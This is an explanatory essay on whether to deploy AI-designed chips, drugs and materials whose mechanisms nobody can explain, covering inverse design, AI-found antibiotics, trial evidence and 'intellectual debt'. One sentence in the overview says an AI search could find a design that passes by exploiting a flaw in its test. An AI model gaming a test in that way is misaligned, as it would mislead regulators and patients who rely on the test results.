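# Deploying AI-designed drugs, materials and processes that nobody can explain

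## What an unexplained artifact is, and which ones AI has produced

AI systems now design drugs, radio chips, materials and industrial processes, and some of their designs work in tests although nobody can explain how. Drug regulators, phone makers and others still have to decide whether these designs should be used. That decision is about the thing designed, and is separate from whether anyone understands the AI model that produced it. Once chemists can make a drug, for example, deleting the model that proposed it would not change what the drug does in the body.

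The best-known example is a set of radio chips for millimetre-wave signals, the kind that 5G modems handle. Engineers at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology designed them with deep learning (software that learns from many examples instead of following written rules) and published the work in Nature Communications on 30 December 2024. The layouts look random. The team manufactured some of the chips, and Live Science reported that they performed better than existing designs. The Engineer quoted Kaushik Sengupta, the Princeton engineer who led the work, as saying, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

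Many of the software's designs did not work at all, and Sengupta stressed that people still have to correct its mistakes. Industry still took an interest, and Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* announced a follow-on grant of nearly $10 million, with Qualcomm, Ericsson and Nokia Bell Labs among the advisers.

An *artifact* is anything made to do a job, such as a drug, a material, a device, an industrial process, or an algorithm like the matrix-multiplication procedure that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found in 2025. Its *mechanism* is the chain of causes that produces its effect. An *unexplained artifact* works in tests, but nobody can state its mechanism. An artifact is *AI-designed* if an AI system proposed or selected it, regardless of who set the goal and ran the tests.

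### How inverse design works

A radio engineer normally works forwards from a known type of circuit, placing familiar components such as coils and transistors, then repeatedly simulating and adjusting the design. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026), an account of work at the University of Southern California (USC), reports that this can take a skilled team months. The process also produces an explanation of the design, because someone chose to include each coil and can usually say why. That explanation can be incomplete. Live Science notes that conventional chips also get too complicated for anyone to follow completely, and that engineers rely on templates because they worked before.

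*Advancing statistical learning and artificial intelligence in nanophotonics inverse design* defines inverse design roughly as having a machine find a geometry that delivers an output the designer has specified. Let *s* stand for a structure (which spots on the chip carry metal) and *f(s)* for its behaviour, for instance how much of a signal gets through at each frequency. Finding *f(s)* from *s* is the forward problem, which can be solved using the laws of electromagnetism because they determine what a given piece of metal does to a radio wave. In inverse design, the designer chooses a wanted behaviour *r*, and the computer searches for an *s* that makes the gap between *f(s)* and *r* as small as possible.

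The search is hard for a couple of reasons. Many different structures can give the same performance, as *Efficient Automatic Design of a 2D TMD FET* points out for transistors, so the problem has no single right answer to home in on. And the space of candidates is enormous. Vinay Chenna, the doctoral student behind the USC chips, puts the number of possible layouts for a single component at 10 to the power of 324, against roughly 10 to the power of 80 atoms in the observable universe. (It takes less than one might think to get there. About 1,076 pixels, each either metal or empty, are enough.)

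Chenna's method for searching this space is simple. His program divides the chip into a three-dimensional grid of tiny pixels, over as many as seven layers of metal. It starts from a recognisable shape, such as a spiral, flips a pixel at random and runs a complete simulation. If the circuit improved, the program keeps the change, and if not, it undoes it. After thousands of rounds, the spiral looks like a QR code, and a commercial foundry has manufactured the result. Combining random change with selection is an old method. Adrian Thompson used it in the 1990s to evolve a working circuit that also puzzled engineers.

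Simulating every candidate in full is slow, so other groups train a neural network to stand in for the simulator. *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* describes this for surfaces that filter or absorb radio waves. The search is practical only because a pre-trained network scores each candidate quickly. The Princeton group had already used deep learning in *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* to avoid the usual routine of choosing a layout type in advance and then sweeping through its settings. By June 2026 the group's software could produce a structure ready for manufacture in about six minutes, according to Toohey (2026) in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*.

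Neither kind of search rewards a layout that a person can follow, because the score counts things like bandwidth, power and efficiency. Readable layouts are probably a tiny minority of the structures that would do the job.

### What exactly nobody knows

The claim that nobody understands an AI design can mean three different things, and discussions quickly go wrong when people confuse them.

They may mean that nobody knows how the AI reached the design, such as why a network ranked one molecule above another. They may mean that nobody knows how the artifact produces its effect, which is the mechanism as defined above. Or they may mean that nobody knows why the effect brings the benefit. This last question is trivial for an amplifier, since the effect, a stronger signal, is what the buyer wants, but in medicine it is often the hardest. Most modern drugs act on a *target*, a molecule in the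 body, usually a protein, and researchers can know that a pill blocks a certain protein but have little idea why blocking it should help the patient.

The three do not always occur together. Chenna's design process is fully known and would fit on an index card. Gruet says that it uses no training data or neural network, and that the results are not "AI chips" in the usual sense. Yet those chips are as unexplained as anything from Princeton. The reverse also happens. For some of the antibiotics below, an opaque network picked the molecule, and biologists then used ordinary laboratory methods to work out how it kills bacteria, without looking inside the network. So an opaque designer is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unexplained artifact. Research on making AI models interpretable may well be valuable, but it would not explain the USC chips.

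### What engineers can compute and what they can understand

The USC chips show that engineers can predict what a design does without being able to explain why it works. Every step of the design went through a full simulation, so the engineers can compute what the finished layout does to a signal. But Chenna says, "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work." His supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, has designed such chips for nearly 30 years and says he cannot explain why his student's layouts are better than his own.

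Engineers can calculate everything the chip does without understanding its layout. An engineer who understood the layout could say, without running a simulation, what a particular patch of metal is for, what would go wrong without it, and which features would be worth copying into a chip for another frequency. Deleting a patch in the simulator shows the effect of removing it, but where every patch interacts with the others, even a long list of these effects may not identify a separate function for each part.

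Sengupta's remarks are a little less clear on this point than Chenna's. In The Engineer, he ties the limits of human understanding to the number of possible configurations, which exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. But a vast number of possible designs doesn't by itself make any one design impossible to understand, just as people can understand a novel without surveying all possible novels. The published remarks seem to leave open whether a patient analyst could eventually explain a particular Princeton chip.

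Someone deciding whether to use a chip can learn from simulation much of what understanding the design would offer. A manufacturer worried about a neighbouring frequency band can simulate how the chip behaves there. An electromagnetic simulation doesn't cover the ageing of the metal, which needs its own model or test. Nobody has a comparable simulator for the human body, so if a drug's mechanism is unknown, the main way to find out what it does in pregnancy or after ten years of daily use is to try it and see.

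This makes it important to be clear about an artifact's *tested range*, the conditions (people, doses, temperatures, durations) under which somebody has tried it. Outside that range, a user relies on a mechanism, a simulation, or the hope that the artifact will behave much the same. Users of an unexplained chip can rely on simulation, but users of an unexplained drug mostly have to hope.

### Sorting the cases

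Here is how the better-documented cases look when sorted by what is unknown about each.

| Artifact | How the design came about | How it produces its effect | Why the effect brings the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton radio chips | Deep learning, opaque | Computable, but nobody can say what each part is for | Obvious |
| USC radio chips | Random changes plus simulation, fully open | Computable, but nobody can say what each part is for | Obvious |
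| Halicin (antibiotic) | Neural network's ranking, opaque | Known in outline | Obvious, if it reaches the infection |
| Abaucin (antibiotic) | Neural network's ranking, opaque | Largely traced | Obvious, if it reaches the infection |
| Zasocitinib (psoriasis pill) | Physics simulation plus machine learning | Known | Largely known |
| Rentosertib (lung-scarring pill) | Generative AI, for target and molecule | Known target | New and thinly tested |
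| Bacteria-killing viruses | AI model that writes genomes, opaque | Partly known from natural relatives | No product yet |

Halicin made AI-found antibiotics famous. In 2020 researchers at MIT trained a model to predict which molecules kill bacteria and ran it over a library of about 6,000 compounds. The model picked out halicin, whose structure differed from that of every existing antibiotic. Scientists had earlier investigated the compound for diabetes, according to Drug Discovery News. The discovery came with a preliminary explanation of how halicin kills bacteria, though people sometimes wrongly cite it as a drug that works for unknown reasons. Bacteria need a difference in acidity across their cell membrane to live, and the review *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* summarises the finding that halicin makes this difference collapse.

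The later paper *Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin as an effective drug* reports that bacteria did not easily become resistant, and that when they did, the mutations clustered in three different functions: making proteins, transporting molecules, and a type of chemical reaction called nitroreduction. One would not expect this pattern from a drug with a single target, so we can probably say at most that halicin's mechanism is known in outline. The paper also reports that rats clear halicin from the blood too fast for it to treat infections throughout the body, and recommends it for gut infections instead. Nobody could have predicted this fast clearance from knowledge of bacterial membranes.

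The explanation of abaucin went further and came at once. Jonathan Stokes's group reported it in 2023 as a drug against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* (Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stokes's group tested a library of molecules on the bacterium, trained a model on the results to separate active from inactive compounds, and used it to screen over 6,500 more molecules. The screen produced nine candidates. The group discarded those that resembled known antibiotics or simply disrupted membranes, and identified abaucin.

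To find the mechanism, the researchers collected bacteria that had become resistant by chance and looked for changes in their DNA. The mutations were just in front of the gene for LolF, part of the machinery that carries certain fat-tagged proteins from the cell's inner membrane to its outer one. The researchers then measured which genes the drug switched on, and the results also suggested a breakdown in that transport system. They published these findings in the same paper as the discovery. Some questions remain open, including how this version of the machinery works. Testing has also been limited, and in mice the drug has only worked on wounds to which the researchers applied it directly. The group's next antibiotic, enterololin, acts on the same transport system.

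Newer projects have AI generate molecules that no library contains, and the explanations of how these work are less detailed. *Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Proteome-Wide Target Prioritization for Drug Discovery against Multidrug-Resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae* describes a project that produced over 36 million candidates, of which 24 reached the laboratory and seven worked against gonorrhoea bacteria. The two best, NG1 and DN1, reduced infection in mice. The review reports only that they seem to disrupt functions of the membrane and the metabolism, without identifying a specific target. *SyntheMol-RL* made 79 of its designs, found 13 that were potent in the dish, and showed that one of them, synthecin, worked on infected wounds in mice. Its abstract names no mechanism. If any AI-designed medicine is unexplained in the full sense, it is most likely to be something like synthecin, and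 it is years away from a pharmacy.

Many AI-designed drugs act on targets that biologists already knew, and it would be a mistake to call them unexplained. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, blocks a protein called TYK2. Biologists knew about TYK2 long before, and deucravacitinib, a pill that blocks the same protein, has been on sale since 2022. Blocking TYK2 dampens IL-23, an immune signal central to psoriasis, according to Dermatology Times, so most of the path from target to clearer skin is also known. The computer contributed a better molecule. Similarly, Generate Biomedicines says it used AI to optimise its asthma antibody, GB-0895, to bind tightly to TSLP, another established target.

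Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is partly explained. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, by blocking the protein TNIK, and AI proposed both the molecule and the target. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a lead investigator says that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. The molecule's immediate action is clear enough, but why it should help a scarred lung is not. Early results are encouraging. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the top dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. Twelve weeks is short for a chronic disease, and a trial of about 320 patients that started in September 2026 will treat people for a year.

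Researchers have used an AI model to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the results were working viruses. The work appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Science* a year later. According to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, the new viruses are more than 90 percent similar to existing ones and attack only the bacterium *E. coli*. Presumably the similarity lets biologists apply much of what they know about the natural relatives, so the unexplained part lies in the differences. The article also raises the question of whether a model would need flu data in its training to recreate the 1918 pandemic strain. That question is important, but it is about what a model can do, and one could answer it without learning how any particular virus works.

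AI systems have proposed large numbers of new materials as well, and for those the pressing issue tends to be how long they last.

### AI-designed drugs at the end of 2026

No AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when AIAIAI.FYI last checked its tracker on 18 November 2026. Zasocitinib is the closest to approval. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA has given it a priority review and that a decision is due in mid-March 2027. European regulators are also reviewing it.

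Their evidence comes from *randomized trials*, which assign people to a treatment or a comparison by chance, so that differences in outcome can be credited to the treatment. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, describes one such trial, which compared zasocitinib with an older pill, deucravacitinib. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of the patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 13.9% of those on deucravacitinib. If nobody had ever heard of TYK2, the patients' skin would have cleared at the same rates and the comparison would be just as sound. Knowing about TYK2 gives some idea of what to expect beyond the tested range, for instance which side effects to watch for after several years.

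People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, would not call it the first AI-approved drug, because the compound dates from 2020. There is no agreed standard for what counts as an AI drug, since AI can help to find the target, design the molecule or predict its behaviour, and a company may use it for any or all of these. Zasocitinib meets the definition used here only weakly, so we would learn very little from an approval in March about how regulators treat drugs that nobody can explain.

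Few AI-discovered drugs have reached human trials. Those that have tend to do better than usual in phase 1, the small first trials that look mainly at safety, but Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, warns that the advantage might not last into later phases. Verge Genomics developed an AI-identified treatment for the nerve disease ALS, but it never got past an early trial. Most drug candidates fail, however they were discovered. By the FDA's rough figures, 70% get through phase 1, a third of those get through phase 2, and 25 to 30% of those that remain get through phase 3, so only six or seven in a hundred pass all three. Most of those that fail presumably had a target and a plausible explanation of why acting on it would help.

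There are roughly three views on what to do with unexplained artifacts. Some people hold that society should use any artifact that does its job in well-run trials, and that scientists can work out the explanation in their own time. Others hold that unexplained artifacts build up what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls *intellectual debt*. They argue that each one may be fine alone, but that a world full of them becomes hard to repair when something goes wrong. A third group holds that AI-made designs need stricter checks than human ones, because a search powerful enough to find an excellent design is also powerful enough to find one that passes by exploiting a flaw in the test.

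## The view that passing tests is enough

The case for using AI designs that nobody can explain starts from the fact that doctors have always used treatments nobody could explain. The philosopher Alex John London made an influential version of this argument in 2019. He was writing about diagnostic software, such as neural networks that look for eye disease in photographs of the retina, and he asked whether hospitals should reject a program because nobody can explain how it reaches its conclusions. His question was about AI models rather than the things they design, but nearly all his evidence comes from drugs and surgery, so his argument arguably fits an AI-designed drug better than diagnostic software.

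### London's argument

London begins with why people expect an explanation. A structural engineer knows which features of the site and materials matter to a bridge, can calculate how the bridge will behave under load, and can tell a town council why one pillar must stay where it is while another could move. Outsiders can then judge whether the engineer decided well. London accepts this standard where the science is good enough to meet it.

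His first premise is that medicine mostly can't meet the demand for an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it eased pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. A wrong theory doesn't help much, and the high failure rate of new drugs suggests that many theories are wrong.

The second premise is that a randomized trial works without a theory, because chance tends to balance the groups even on factors nobody has thought of. London concludes that a well-run trial usually deserves more trust than the theory people offer to explain its result.

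The last step in the argument is that a hospital will miss more disease if it picks the less accurate of two programs because its doctors can follow the reasoning. In London's words, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice." He also responds to people who would rather trust a doctor. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in the trials, the doctor guesses, based on experience that he or she often can't explain, and an equally good doctor might guess differently. Researchers can at least run a program on thousands of cases and count its mistakes.

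London objects to a blanket rule requiring explanations, but not to looking for them. He wants developers to test a program on data from several settings until they find where it stops working, and then compare it with existing care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about. He thinks regulators should approve it only for the tasks it was tested on, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards.

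Doctors were ranking trials above theory long before London. The Incidental Economist's *The rise and fall of bone marrow transplantation for breast cancer* quotes the 1992 article that announced "evidence-based medicine", a movement that played down "pathophysiologic rationale", meaning reasoning from how a disease works. London has allies on software too. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Boris Babic and colleagues argued in *Science* that people who want to require explanations overstate the benefits and undercount the drawbacks. Some members of the public seem to agree. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less likely to put explanation ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. (Hatherley and his co-authors are critics of London, so they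 had no reason to play this up.)

### Three treatments that made sense

London's historical cases are all treatments that had a good story behind them.

For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer with the Halsted radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, the chest muscles under it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. They reasoned that the more tissue they took out, the less cancer would be left to come back. In 1971 American researchers began a randomized trial to test this. They divided 1,079 women whose lymph nodes seemed clear into three groups. One group had the radical operation. The other two had only the breast removed, one with radiation afterwards and the other with the nodes taken out later if cancer appeared in them. A further 586 women, whose nodes seemed to contain cancer, had either the radical operation or breast removal with radiation.

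*Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing radical mastectomy, total mastectomy* (2002) gives the results as hazard ratios, which compare the death rates of two groups over the whole follow-up, with 1 meaning no difference. Among women with clear nodes, the death rate after the smaller operation was 1.08 times that of the radical group when the smaller operation was combined with radiation, and 1.03 times without it. Among women with affected nodes, it was 1.06 times. Chance could easily account for all three differences, but the margins of error are fairly wide. For the ratio of 1.03, the data fit anything from a 13% lower death rate to a 23% higher one, and the researchers concede that they could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. Still, surgeons had spent decades doing a much more mutilating operation that nobody could show saved more lives.

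Oncologists had meanwhile adopted a better theory, that breast cancer often spreads through the body early, before any surgeon can cut it out. *High-dose therapy*, a report on a 1994 meeting, gives this as a reason for chemotherapy, and notes that chemotherapy after surgery, together with hormone treatment, does prolong life. But in the 1980s, according to *A Review of Allogeneic Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, oncologists also adopted the idea that a higher dose would bring a better response. Very high doses destroy the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, so doctors collected some of the patient's own marrow or stem cells beforehand and put them back afterwards.

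The early results looked good. At the 1994 meeting Bill Peters of Duke University reported that 20% of a group of patients with poor prospects were alive and free of disease after five years, although the treatment had killed 18%. However, only women whose cancer had already shrunk under ordinary chemotherapy went on to high doses, and such women would probably outlive the average patient whatever treatment followed. Peters's audience heard that randomized trials were still needed.

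Stadtmauer, O'Neill and colleagues (2000) ran a randomized trial, reported in *Conventional-Dose Chemotherapy Compared with High-Dose Chemotherapy plus Autologous Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Transplantation*. From 553 women with cancer that had spread, they selected only those who had responded to ordinary chemotherapy, then randomly assigned 110 to high-dose treatment and 89 to continued ordinary doses. After three years, 32% of the high-dose group were alive, against 38% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The cancer took 9.6 months to get worse in one group and 9.0 in the other.

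By then more than 20,000 American women had received the treatment and many had died of it, according to *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised*, written by a patient advocate. The treatment's popularity also delayed the trials. Testing Treatments' *bone marrow transplantation* explains that researchers expected to enrol about 1,000 women in two studies within three years, but it took seven because women could get the transplant without joining a trial. The dose theory was partly right. In a pooled analysis of 15 randomized trials in women with high-risk cancer at an earlier stage, high doses held off relapse, but the women lived no longer.

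London presents this as a case of doctors misled by a theory, but they were also misled by tests. Several small trials in the late 1980s had reported promising results, and a regulator who accepted shrinking tumours as proof would have approved the transplant. London's view therefore depends heavily on which tests count.

His third case is a vitamin trial. *Effects of a combination of beta carotene and vitamin A* reports on 18,314 smokers, former smokers and workers exposed to asbestos, who took either a daily supplement or a placebo in a trial meant to prevent lung cancer. The supplement group had 28% more lung cancer and a 17% higher risk of dying from any cause. The researchers stopped the trial 21 months early. In 1994, a Finnish trial had already reported 18% more lung cancers among male smokers taking beta carotene.

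It would have been nearly impossible to notice this harm without a trial. The 18,314 participants had 388 new lung cancers in about 73,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year). If the two groups were of roughly equal size, the supplement caused a little over one extra case a year for every thousand people taking it. A doctor with a few hundred patients who smoke would see lung cancers anyway and have no reason to blame the supplement. Nobody had to know why the supplement was harmful before telling people to stop taking it.

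The belief in beta-carotene rested on data as well as theory. People with higher levels of it had lower rates of lung cancer, as *Risk factors for lung cancer and for intervention effects in CARET* recounts. The pattern was real, but it was a bad guide to what the pills would do. Neural networks also learn patterns from data, so when one picks out a molecule as a likely antibiotic, its choice is in much the same position as the beta-carotene hypothesis before the trial.

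London's three cases are strong evidence against trusting an untested theory. But in each, the choice was between a theory and a trial. Someone deciding about an AI-designed drug will normally insist on trial results either way, and wants to know what an explanation would add to them. Learning that from history would require comparing treatments that had all passed good trials, some understood and some not, and London's cases don't allow that comparison.

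### Does the argument carry over to drugs?

The lawyer Matt Scherer takes a similar view in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks of Things We Don't Understand* (2017). He says society decided long ago that people may use a drug nobody fully understands, provided its makers test it thoroughly first. He points out that Edward Jenner developed his smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, when nobody had discovered viruses and the leading theory blamed infectious disease on bad-smelling fumes. Pharmacologists still have only hypotheses about why tricyclic antidepressants seem to help with both depression and nerve pain.

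Scherer thought an FDA-style regime would be neither practical nor effective for software as complex as AI systems, and expected courts to push companies into more testing instead. He also warned that expensive testing favours big companies, as it has in the drug industry. His doubts about whether the regime fits don't apply to AI-designed drugs, because the FDA can ask for the same trials whether a chemist or a neural network came up with the molecule.

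But he is too confident in those trials when he writes that testing would "very likely" have exposed any hidden dangers. That is plausible for common harms that appear quickly, but a year-long trial of 3,000 people will probably include no cases of a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, and it can't detect one that takes a decade to develop.

One reply to London is that lithium differs from opaque software. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but does know who took part in the trials, how old they were and how often they improved, and can compare all this with the patient. A doctor who passes on an opaque program's recommendation knows none of it. This seems a fair objection to opaque software, but an AI-designed drug that has been through trials is like lithium, since the doctor can look up the trials. According to the same reply, a doctor may even act on a program's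 suggestion after checking it independently. Published trials of the suggested drug are one way to check.

One point in the reply does count against unexplained drugs. Doctors often have to treat a drug's side effects, and they need a rough idea of how the drug works to avoid prescribing something that cancels it out. They can sometimes find these conflicts by testing, but only one combination at a time.

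Other critics think London was wrong to compare software with pills. They say a diagnostic program is more like a stethoscope, and regulators should require its makers to explain how they built it, including what data they chose, what they optimised for and why. This makes sense for software, which may keep changing after release. It would achieve much less for a drug, because a full record of how a network arrived at a molecule wouldn't tell anyone what the molecule does in pregnancy. The record could still have one use, showing which score the search optimised, in case the design earned that score by some trick.

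Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, also find the comparison weaker than it seems. Experience has shown that randomized trials work for drugs even when nobody understands the mechanisms, but that doesn't mean they will work for other things nobody understands. Software fails in its own ways. A program may learn to spot cancer from some irrelevant feature of a scan, or it may go out of date, as one trained on the early symptoms of COVID-19 could when the virus changed. Researchers can run trials on software. One trial assigned 80,033 women to have their mammograms read either by two people or by one person with AI support, and the two methods found cancer at similar rates, though the second took much less work. But Ratti and Zuchowski treat drug testing as a source of ideas that may not work for software.

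Most drugs don't lose their effectiveness over time, but antibiotics do because bacteria evolve resistance. A trial result for an unexplained antibiotic therefore stays reliable for less time than one for a psoriasis pill. Knowing the mechanism helps here, since the biologists who traced how abaucin works also learned where in the bacterium's DNA to look for resistance.

Hatherley and colleagues object that better accuracy may not make patients healthier. A doctor has to interpret the program's output, and people tend to reject advice from algorithms they don't understand, even when the advice is good. Preferring accurate black boxes could therefore itself be a lethal prejudice. They accept, however, that the use of unexplained drugs is a strong argument against banning opaque tools outright.

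Whether this objection weakens the case for an unexplained drug depends on what the tests measured. Halicin killed bacteria in a dish, which is like scoring well on a set of test images, but it has not proved to be a general treatment for infections. A randomized trial that counts deaths is different because its result already reflects doctors' doubts and patients' missed doses. London asks for trials of this kind even for software, so the objection applies mostly to people who would approve something based on a laboratory score.

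Hatherley and his co-authors also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple programs often perform as well as opaque ones, and that people should use an opaque one for a high-stakes decision only when no interpretable one performs as well. London could probably accept the equivalent rule for drugs. He objects to choosing something that works less well, which is no reason to prefer an unexplained drug when an understood one is just as good.

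### Chips and materials

London's first premise is about medicine, which he contrasts with structural engineering, where the theory is good. Radio chips are like structural engineering in this respect, because the laws of electromagnetism are not in doubt, so the argument that explanations are unreliable anyway doesn't apply to them. The case for using unexplained chips doesn't need that argument, since a manufacturer can rely on simulation and then measure thousands of copies on a test bench. The stakes are also lower. Rejecting an unexplained antibiotic could lead to deaths if nothing else works against the infection, while rejecting an unexplained amplifier mostly means giving up some bandwidth or battery life.

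For materials, the premise about testing fails. A builder can't wait fifty years to see how a new cement performs at that age, and no trial design can solve this problem.

Physicists have a related view, that what matters is whether other people can get the same result. Malone, in *AI's black box problem*, quotes the theoretical physicist David Sutherland: "I would certainly say reproducibility [is more important] than interpretability." Sutherland was talking about AI models in particle physics, where large review committees check nearly everything before publication. Applied to drugs and materials, his standard would mean that a second laboratory can repeat the same trial or make the same material and get the same result. This protects against flukes and fraud, and a surprising amount of published science would fail it. But repeating a test doesn't show what happens outside the conditions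 it covered. Ten more 12-week trials of rentosertib, the AI-designed pill for scarred lungs, would give doctors a great deal of evidence about the first 12 weeks but none about the second year. Malone adds that a model must also behave robustly across different datasets and conditions. That is much harder to achieve.

### Does the use resemble the tests?

This view depends on people using the artifact under conditions like those of the tests. London recognizes this, and worked out a version of the point for drugs with Jonathan Kimmelman. As Ratti and Zuchowski explain it, a molecule becomes a treatment only in combination with a dose, a schedule, a type of patient, a list of other drugs to avoid and so on. Researchers vary these to find the combination with the best balance of benefit and harm, and the boundaries past which the drug stops being worth taking. The resulting treatment is reliable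 inside those boundaries. It is reliable for a new patient only if that patient is similar enough to the people they tested, which the doctor has to judge.

No patient is exactly like the people in a trial, and it is hard to know which differences matter. Doctors ignore differences in eye colour but take differences in kidney function seriously because they have some idea of how the body gets rid of drugs. So judging whether a patient is similar enough to the trial participants depends on some theory, which London's argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

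The vitamin trial, for example, enrolled smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers, and the researchers limited their conclusion to people like that. Without a mechanism or a trial in non-smokers, nobody can say whether people who have never smoked should worry about beta-carotene pills. If the harm comes from something the supplement does in damaged lungs, they probably shouldn't. If it comes from something the supplement does in everybody, they should, although a 28% increase in a very small risk is still very small.

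Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that a drug with an unknown mechanism is still a chemical in a body that people know a good deal about. Researchers can measure how fast the kidneys clear it without knowing what it does to the disease, just as they measured how fast rats clear halicin. They can also test more widely to find the drug's limits by experiment. Wider testing helps only up to a point. If just ten yes-or-no characteristics affect how patients respond (pregnant or not, diabetic or not, and so on), there are 1,024 kinds of patient, and no trial enrols enough people to study each of them.

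Doctors must then extrapolate or refuse to prescribe. London would limit diagnostic software to the uses that developers have tested, and the same rule would be the cautious choice for unexplained drugs. But it would deny those drugs to many of the people whom trials tend to leave out, such as pregnant women and very old patients with several illnesses, some of whom would have benefited. Like a demand for explanations, the rule can cause deaths by withholding drugs that would help. Knowing the mechanism might let doctors treat more of these patients safely, but the surgeons who performed radical mastectomies thought they knew the mechanism and were wrong even about the patients they operated on.

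## The view that unexplained artifacts build up a debt

London considers treatments one at a time. Jonathan Zittrain agrees with him about any single drug, and thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving one because nobody knew how it worked. But he worries about a society that accepts unexplained artifacts thousands of times without keeping track. He first made this argument on Medium in *Intellectual Debt* (2019), and revised it as a handbook chapter (2022).

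The term "intellectual debt" is modeled on technical debt in software, which programmers take on when they make a quick fix that saves work now but makes later changes harder. Zittrain's example of technical debt is the Royal Bank of Scotland, which applied a routine patch to its payment software in 2012. Millions of customers could not withdraw money or check their balances, and the bank needed days to work out what had gone wrong. People take on intellectual debt when they use an answer and leave the explanation for later. Like borrowing money, this can be worthwhile, but a company that sells an unexplained product collects most of the gains, while other people bear much of the harm from any surprises.

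### Why many unexplained answers might be worse than one

Zittrain writes mainly about machine-learning software and uses drug discovery as an older example of finding answers before explanations. His three reasons for concern don't all apply equally well to drugs and chips.

One problem is that people who don't know why something works can't predict how it will behave in unusual conditions. Students at MIT imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat, and Google's image software classified it as guacamole with high confidence. Drugs don't face deliberate attacks like this, although evolving bacteria come fairly close. But doctors do give drugs to unusual patients. *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* (Aronson, La Caze and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of enoxaparin, a blood thinner that doctors usually dose by body weight. The body clears it at a rate that depends more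 on lean weight than on total weight. This hardly matters for the leaner patients who often enter trials, but an obese patient who gets a dose based on total weight may get a dangerous amount. Doctors can predict this because they know how the body removes the drug.

Zittrain also argues that unexplained things interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a used book about flies on Amazon for just over $1.7 million. Two sellers were apparently setting their prices by formula. One charged 99.83% of the other's price, and the other then charged 127.059% of the first's. Together the formulas raised the price by about 27% each round, so a $50 book would pass $1.7 million after 44 rounds. Both formulas were simple, and anyone who knew both could have spotted the problem immediately. It arose because nobody had compared them, which can happen with well-understood things too.

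His last reason, which he considers the most profound, is that research may shift from seeking explanations to seeking answers. Companies can be satisfied with answers without a theory, and they hold much of the data. The academics who most want to develop the theory may never see the answers, and funders who reward answers may draw them away from theory anyway.

In *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, worries that AI systems will produce theories that predict well but that no person can follow, so people will need AI to explain them too. He compares this to chess, where grandmasters trust an engine's move because the engine wins, even when they can't say why the move is good. If institutions also train fewer scientists because AI is faster, fewer people will be able to check its work. And if the same AI model proposes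 a result and then tests it, the model's mistakes may go unnoticed because the test shares its blind spots. Jeannot wants AI-driven science to continue under better conditions.

This is a prediction, and the AI-designed antibiotics don't yet settle it. Researchers explained abaucin right away, but some of the newer molecules are still unexplained.

### Counting the combinations

Zittrain writes that as unexplained drugs multiply, the number of tests needed to find harmful interactions "must scale exponentially". This is wrong for interactions between two drugs, the kind people mostly worry about. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* drugs, so doubling the number of drugs roughly quadruples the number of pairs. In *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets*, Santos, Ursu and colleagues (2016) matched 1,578 approved drugs to their targets, and that many drugs form 1,244,253 pairs. They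 also form *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6, or about 654 million, combinations of three, and doubling the number of drugs multiplies that by about eight.

Exponential growth would mean that each new drug multiplies the total. That happens only if we count combinations of every size, because a new drug can be added to or left out of each existing combination, which doubles the number. For 1,578 drugs this gives about 10 to the power of 475 combinations, most of which nobody will ever take.

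Even pairs of drugs are hard to test, because their number grows roughly with the square of the number of drugs. A trial of each pair with 40 volunteers would take about 50 million people. A single new drug adds 1,578 pairs, and a hundred new drugs add 162,750. Many patients also take more than two drugs. Ten drugs make 45 pairs, and there are more than 10 to the power of 25 ways to choose ten drugs from the list, so most patients on ten drugs are probably taking a combination that nobody has studied.

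### How a shared enzyme shortens the list

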